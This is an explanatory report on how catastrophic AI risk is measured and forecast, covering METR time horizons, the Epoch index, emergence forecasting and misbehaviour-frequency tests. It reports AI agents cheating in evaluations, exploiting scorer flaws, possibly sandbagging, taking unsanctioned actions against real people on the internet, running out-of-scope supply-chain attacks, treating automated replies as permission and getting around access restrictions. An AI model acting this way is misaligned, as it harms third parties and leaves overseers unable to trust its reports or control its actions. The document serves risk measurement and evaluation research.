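# Tracking and forecasting catastrophic AI risks: which indicators can be measured and how reliable they are

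## What counts as a catastrophic AI risk, and who tracks it

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an advanced AI system will cause, or help people to cause, death or economic loss on a very large scale. These systems are mostly general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn patterns from huge amounts of data. They can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions or, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks by origin. Malicious use means people using a model to do harm, such as designing a weapon or attacking a computer network. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy.

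Nobody has yet recorded mass death caused by an AI system, so forecasters can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires. They have to rely on test scores, experiments, reports of smaller incidents and expert judgement.

### The basic terms

A hazard is anything with the potential to do harm. A model that can write working malware is a hazard even while it sits unused on a server. Risk also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they try and how well their targets defend themselves. In numbers, risk is how often a harmful chain of events starts, times the chance that it completes, times the harm it does. Suppose that criminals attempt ten attacks a year on hospital networks, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that each success costs $50 million. The risk is then $5 million a year. Now take a chain that starts once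 in fifty years, completes one time in ten and costs $500 billion. It works out at $1 billion a year, two hundred times as much, and an analyst could watch for decades without seeing it happen once. (All these figures are invented.)

A leading indicator changes before the harm does. One example in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known software vulnerability. The success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that these losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Higher CyberGym scores may never lead to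 losses, and the FBI's total covers crime committed both with and without AI.

A measurement is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. If the exam questions were in a model's training data, the model can score full marks from memory, and the score is not a valid measure of reasoning. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. If the same model passes 40% of a test on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, a single run of that test is not very reliable. A measurement can have either property without the other. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable but not valid.

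News reports can also misstate a valid measurement. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, describes this as a doubling of AI's "task complexity", which is a much broader claim that nobody had measured.

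Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires cases with known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected probabilities of catastrophe from 272 experts, and they describe the results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

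### Four meanings of "catastrophe"

There is no agreement on how much harm counts as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and practised forecasters, uses two definitions in a single survey, one for a global catastrophe and one for a smaller "major harm event". In an MIT-hosted project, Saeri and his co-authors used a five-level severity scale with "catastrophic" at the top. Their study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers. A fourth definition, from October 2026, comes from researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, who imagined a major act of AI-enabled terrorism to work out in advance what would have allowed it. One of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, gave their threshold in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic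 AI risk?* and explained that they took it from definitions in certain frontier AI laws.

| Definition | Deaths | Financial loss | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period | None given | AI as the direct cause |
| Catastrophic harm, Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Also civilisation-scale damage, such as global democratic collapse; 2025 to 2030 |
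| Major harm event, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 | $100 billion | Any AI-driven event before the end of 2050 |
| Major AI-enabled terrorism, Belfer Center, in Harvard Gazette | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Terrorism only |

Estimates on different rows cannot be compared directly. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the first row requires about 16 million times as many deaths as the third. In one survey, the same experts put the smaller event at 62% by 2050 and the larger one at between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that quotes either figure as "the risk of an AI catastrophe".

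The money column causes a separate problem, because in the last three rows an event can qualify by deaths or by financial damage alone. If the two thresholds are meant to be equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100,000 on the MIT scale, $20 million for the Belfer Center, and $2 billion for FRI's smaller event. Presumably nobody chose these ratios as the value of a life, but they affect what a forecaster has in mind. On the MIT scale, the financial threshold is by far the easier to reach, since a single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. An expert who assigns a high probability to "catastrophic" harm may be thinking of a financial shock in which few people die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the anchors at a given level may not be equivalent. For FRI's smaller event, the death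 threshold is easier to reach, and one airliner crash caused by AI would meet it. On the MIT scale, the same crash would rank as "substantial", a label for harms with 1 to 99 casualties.

FRI's percentages and the UN panel's findings also cover different sets of dangers. FRI's forecasters name autonomous and AI-assisted military systems among the likelier sources of a major harm event, but the General Assembly resolution that created the UN panel limits its work to the non-military domain.

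### Who keeps watch

The companies that build the models have the most information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others test their own systems for dangerous abilities before release, and only they can see how customers use their closed models. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. Each framework describes how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve, usually using thresholds it sets for itself.

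Several organisations outside the companies also take measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with technical staff, tests leading models for abilities such as hacking and helping with biological or chemical weapons. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects test results and data on the computing power behind the models. The UN panel used Epoch's data for its chart of AI progress. Incident databases record harms that have already occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and MIT each maintain one, and EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

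Other groups use such measurements to judge risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, builds models that connect test scores to estimates of harm. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, studies how developers and governments should assess risks and decide which ones to accept. FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate.

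Two international efforts review the whole field. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The UN General Assembly established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027.

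The panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The panel reports that answers to public tests leak into training data, and that models now score so close to perfect on many tests that the tests no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models mislead evaluators, and some can detect when they are being tested. Agents are also hard to test because they act for long periods without supervision and may interact with other agents in ways that a test of a single agent cannot reveal. Government experts mainly receive whatever test results developers choose to share. The panel describes responses such as harder tests in working software environments, research into models' internal workings, and monitoring after release, but its mandate keeps it from prescribing policy.

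The panel draws no conclusion on several questions. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use an engineered pathogen, yet the panel considers the real extent of that risk poorly understood. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, said in a statement released by the United Nations (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. The lack of a guarantee is not a forecast, because it is compatible with a probability of one in three or one in a million.

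These bodies are also not all independent of one another. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, AISI provides its secretariat, a SaferAI researcher led one of its chapters, people from Epoch AI and GovAI helped write it, and FRI contributed forecasts. The UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. When several of these bodies repeat a figure, it may come from a single measurement, as the doubling of task lengths does.

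### The evaluation gap

Bengio and his co-authors call the central difficulty the "evaluation gap": a model's performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The tests pose contained problems that can be marked, whereas actual work and actual wrongdoing involve unfamiliar tools, missing information and long sequences of steps in which one early mistake can ruin the rest. Test results therefore often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The same reasoning applies to dangerous uses. A model may answer every question about a pathogen correctly while the person asking has no laboratory, materials or bench skills. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how far such material barriers still hold people back.

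Tests can also understate the danger. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. The United Nations panel adds that a model could lower its score on purpose, with or without instructions from a person. Analysts cannot correct for these errors as they could for a constant exaggeration, because the errors run in both directions and there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate their size.

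Developers have already had to act under these conditions. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a weaker finding than evidence that the models were dangerous, and it calls for a different kind of decision. Records of real harm cannot settle the matter yet either. Data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks, according to the Safety Report as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Governments thus face what Bengio and his co-authors call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but the harm may occur while governments wait for conclusive data.

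### From measurement to decision

In principle, the work has four steps, which cyberattacks can illustrate. First, testers measure what share of the systems in a test a model can break into. Second, analysts estimate the risk by combining that result with the number of likely attackers, their chances against real defences and the damage from each successful attack. Third, forecasters project the risk over time, which adds uncertainty because models, attackers and defences will all have changed in two years. Fourth, somebody decides whether to release the model, restrict it or stop its development. Each step adds new assumptions, and an error in the first affects all the others.

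In practice people skip steps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a select group of organisations access to its model Mythos, which had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for exceptional security. The United Nations panel describes the findings and the restriction in some detail, but its account does not estimate the damage that a general release would have done. Decisions can also influence forecasts. When FRI asked in May and June when a major government would restrict an AI release, forecasters who expected a restriction soon cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which was based largely on test results, as evidence that models had become dangerous.

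## Measuring capabilities and extrapolating the trend

Most tests of AI models produce a percentage score, which makes it hard to track progress over time. A test that was difficult for the best models in 2024 may be saturated by 2026, with scores too close to perfect to tell models apart. Researchers then write a harder test, but 60% on the new test can't be compared directly with 90% on the old one. METR addresses this problem by converting test results into hours of human work, and Epoch AI does so by placing many tests on one scale. People frequently cite both measures in arguments about catastrophic risk, usually by extrapolating their trends.

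### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, is rated at eight hours.

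To measure how long tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and collected more than 800 timed attempts. It rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the rating. This excludes failed attempts, which were common. On tasks that take a minute or more, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times, so its researchers estimated the length.

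Next, an AI agent tries each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. METR fits h and β separately to each agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86 (invented figures, using natural logarithms) would have an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their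 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

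That split matters for misuse because a criminal who can retry freely will eventually complete the mixed third of tasks, but retrying does little for tasks the model always fails. Somebody who gets only one attempt, and faces arrest if it goes wrong, needs reliability far above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

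### Drawing the line

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at a constant interval, which they estimated at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The models ranged from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The researchers trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. The data showed no sign of levelling off, but this is weak evidence that the trend will continue, because the early part of a curve that later flattens looks just like an exponential.

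In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, re-estimated 14 models and published three doubling times for the horizon. Starting the fit in 2019 gives 196 days, starting in 2023 gives 131, and starting in 2024 gives 89. The choice of starting year matters when extrapolating. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, would take a 13.3-fold increase, or 3.7 doublings.

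| Start of the fit | METR's doubling time | Time needed for 3.7 doublings | Date of a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 730 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 490 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 330 days | January 2027 |

Changing the first year of the fit moves the date by 13 months, although the starting point and the underlying results are the same. There is no neutral way to choose that year. A long series includes more models, but early ones such as GPT-2 have little in common with an agent that debugs software for hours. The fit from 2024 is closer to current practice, but it relies on a handful of models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the fast pace will ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up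 a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

The choice of tasks also affected the slope of the trend. On the enlarged suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Results since then fit the faster trend lines better. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, notes that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks of about a work week and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to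 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. If a work week is 40 hours, a one-month horizon of 160 hours is two doublings away, which would be April 2027 counting from Astra's release in September 2026. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The new figure is somewhat uncertain because most of the human times in the updated suite are estimates. If METR's staff estimate 40 hours for tasks that would really take a person 20, the reported horizon is twice as long as it should be.

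The UK AI Security Institute tracks a similar measure for hacking, which bears more directly on catastrophic misuse. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 the newest models had exceeded that trend. Because the acceleration also appears in a second organisation's tasks, it is less likely to be a quirk of METR's tasks. The evaluation gap applies to these tests too.

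### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability without using the time humans take to complete tasks. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks, which are standard tests that different developers run. It then fits S-shaped curves to all the scores at once, which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness (how sharply scores rise with capability). A score of 50% on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than 50% on an easy one. Epoch can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The approach comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Kwa and colleagues also drew on this theory, but they based each task's difficulty on human times instead of inferring it from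 the models' results.

However, a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the scale. Epoch set the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models. Nobody can convert a ten-point gain into hours of work, let alone into a level of danger.

Even so, the index is a useful check on the time horizon because it covers much more than software. The two don't always agree. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that Anthropic's Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI, although its time horizon had caused alarm online. Later readings differ by company. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch finds since late 2024, the Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют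 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's version shows a sharper change. In a November report, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. METR's analysis includes systems that Anthropic has built but not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. If he's right, outsiders who extrapolate from public releases will notice an acceleration months after the company does.

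### How the numbers go wrong

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on reporting by The Decoder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

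*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this gives Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, as many as separate 12 hours from 160 hours in the table above. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", which seems fair.

Marcus attributes the lack of headroom to the 50% success threshold and argues that the same tasks would leave plenty of headroom at 80%, and more at 95%. He is right about 80%, because that horizon is several times shorter and METR has more tasks of that length. The 95% horizon has the same problem as the 99% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues didn't have enough tasks to measure with confidence.

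Cheating causes even larger errors. Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs automatically, has people review them, and must then decide how to count them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on that decision. The lowest and highest figures are over four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at one doubling every 89 days. METR did not consider the figures robust, and reporting any one of them without comment would mislead readers.

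Ordinary mistakes in the analysis matter less. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from about 14.5 hours to about 12, but it hardly changed the trend. Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results file with data to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

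A score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of a small game without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher score is arguably a better guide to danger, because a determined attacker will not choose the weaker setup. Capability elicitation is the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's full ability. When it is done poorly, a test gives at best a lower bound on that ability. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

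Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics. In February OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and found that at least 59% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Errors like these lower the highest score a model can reach, so a model that appears stuck may have solved everything that can be solved. Kwa and colleagues had used SWE-bench Verified to check whether their trend held elsewhere, and the doubling time they got, around 70 days, now deserves less weight because of the flawed tests.

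Correcting a test doesn't keep it useful for long. Astra scored 98% on the repaired version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best score on the original version had been about 5% in July 2025.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Even if METR had enough long tasks and no cheating, a 40-hour horizon would only describe work that comes with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are too contrived and the sample of human testers is too small and unrepresentative. His facts about the tasks come largely from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as novelty or limited resources, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. They also gave some of METR's real software problems to outside contractors, who took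 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. A "two-hour task" may therefore take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes.

The trend could still be right even if the horizons are too high. If models are worse at messy work by a constant factor, the horizon still doubles at the same rate, and a tenfold exaggeration delays any given milestone by only 3.3 doubling times. Kwa and colleagues found support for a constant factor, since performance improved about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the tidier half. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam disputes that the factor is constant, using data from inside AI companies. As Faisal reports, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give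 values 33 and 41 times higher, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's own figures also show a large gap. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% horizon on this work at roughly two or three hours, while the estimate from METR's tasks is about forty. The growth is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate understates the progress, which may partly explain the widening gap Naam describes.

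METR has begun to test messier work directly, but with far fewer tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing it on five tasks that were long or required a lot of judgement. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The November update includes a task in which models design an AI evaluation for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below" it a year earlier.

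A different remedy is to measure cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure should saturate later because it records the amount of improvement instead of a pass or fail. However, it has covered only one contest so far and depends on a rough estimate of the human cost.

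How useful a time horizon is for assessing catastrophic risk probably depends on the kind of harm. Breaking into a computer resembles METR's tasks in that the attacker quickly finds out whether a step worked. But few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, whereas one careless command can alert a real target and end the intrusion. Growing a pathogen requires physical skill and produces slow, ambiguous results, and no task in the suite closely resembles it.

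### Can anyone predict a sudden jump?

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that abilities improve gradually. Developers have known since about 2020 that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as they add computing power and data. These regularities, called scaling laws, looked for a time like a general forecasting method. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted the pass rate on a set of programming problems, but it admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict.

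Some of the apparent jumps in measured capability come from the scoring. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 12% of the time, and at 95% it does so 36% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the completion rate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a more general version of this argument in 2023. It is a reason for forecasters to measure the steps, but the danger may still lie in the completed task.

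*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examines abilities that appear abruptly during training. Howe chose induction, the ability to recognize a sequence that occurred earlier and continue it the same way. Researchers already knew that a simpler mechanism, which looks back at the preceding word, forms first. Howe proposed monitoring the inside of the model for this mechanism and treating it as a warning that induction would follow.

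Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values. He also trained 15 that could not acquire induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. He used these blocked models to count false alarms, which earlier work on warning signs had not done. In the 30 ordinary models, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The precursor gave a median of 975 steps' warning, about 15% of the run, and ranked the models almost perfectly by when the ability would arrive (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected a change already under way. Forecast windows 300 steps wide contained the true time for all 15 models he had held back for checking. None of the blocked models set off the alarm.

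Howe then publicly committed to the rule before applying it to new models. It was right for 10 out of 10 models when he changed their width and the amount of repetition, and for 9 out of 10 when he changed the artificial language. More usefully, he tried to break the rule by building a language in which the precursor was helpful in its own right, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could never learn induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well as the precursor removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, more than doubled the delay between the alarm and induction. He replaced the fixed delay with a ratio that predicts induction at about 1.19 times the training step at which the alarm goes off, and this held for all five new models.

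The experiments are careful but very small. One person ran them on a single graphics card, using two-layer models and artificial languages, and registered his predictions in his own public repository instead of with a third party. The timing varied so little that a constant guess of step 6,500 would have been within about 900 steps every time. The predictions therefore narrowed an already modest uncertainty.

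Howe acknowledges that the models that worry governments differ from this case, because most dangerous abilities, unlike induction, have no known precursor. Nobody knows, for example, what forms inside a model shortly before it becomes able to plan an attack on a power grid. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it has no set of near-identical runs from which to learn the usual delay between precursor and ability. Nor does it have versions blocked from developing the ability, which it would need to count false alarms. Howe suggests that developers start by creating these blocked versions, training models without the data that a given ability needs.

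## Estimating how often models misbehave, including behaviour too rare for tests

Time horizons and the Epoch index measure what a model can do when a tester wants it to succeed. They don't measure how often it will do something harmful that nobody requested. Researchers call this tendency the model's propensity. It can be very different from ability, because a model may be able to do something harmful but rarely do it.

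### Counting failures

To measure a tendency, testers write a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to overstep, define what counts as overstepping, and count how often it happens over many runs. One run isn't enough because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. AISI measured cheating in its hacking exercises this way. It defines cheating as pursuing the goal by means that the rules forbid or that lie outside the task's scope (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the other four models tried in 7.8% to 12.6% of runs (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

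A frequency estimated from a limited number of runs needs a confidence interval. The standard error of a proportion p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4. Its 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 11% to 17%. GPT-5.5's rate of 11.4% falls within that interval, so GPT-5.5 may be no more honest than GPT-5.4.

AISI obtained a more alarming count by accident in July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs (8%) in which an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, Wilson's formula, a version of the interval that suits small counts, gives a range of 4.5% to 14%.

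However, the 8% doesn't describe any particular model. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, as broken down below.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Frequency | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
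| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

If AISI had left Mythos 5 out, the overall figure would have been about 1%.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The 43 runs therefore give less information than 43 independent trials would. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents with correct instructions also broke them.

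AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity, and had opened internet access so that agents could download tools. The instructions named the systems in and out of scope but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. The count therefore measures how often an unfiltered model misbehaves under pressure. Estimating how often the public would encounter such behaviour also requires knowing how often the filters miss it and how often ordinary users set comparable tasks. If the filters missed one attempt in 50 (an invented figure), the 21% for Mythos 5 would fall to 0.4%, before allowing for the easier tasks that ordinary users set. The unfiltered figure is more relevant inside AI companies and testing institutes, where staff sometimes run models without these filters.

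### Two rankings of the same models

AISI later built a simulation based on the summer's incidents. In tests before its release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The cyber classifiers were off again, but this time the agents had no access to live systems. AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. This summary may have encouraged the model to look for another route.

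Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. If each model did have 48 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The frequency depends heavily on the wording of the task. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, cites an AISI figure of up to 12% for runs where it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. The frequency also depends on the scoring rule. Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably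 automated. A lenient scorer might excuse some of those runs.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order to AISI's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, OpenAI planted decoy answers in the infrastructure around very hard hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's had a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction. OpenAI ran the restriction tests without its system-level safeguards, so a difference in filters probably doesn't explain the disagreement with AISI.

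The jump from 6.3% to 29.2% may partly reflect a difference in skill. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so Sol might have attempted attacks just as often but failed more.

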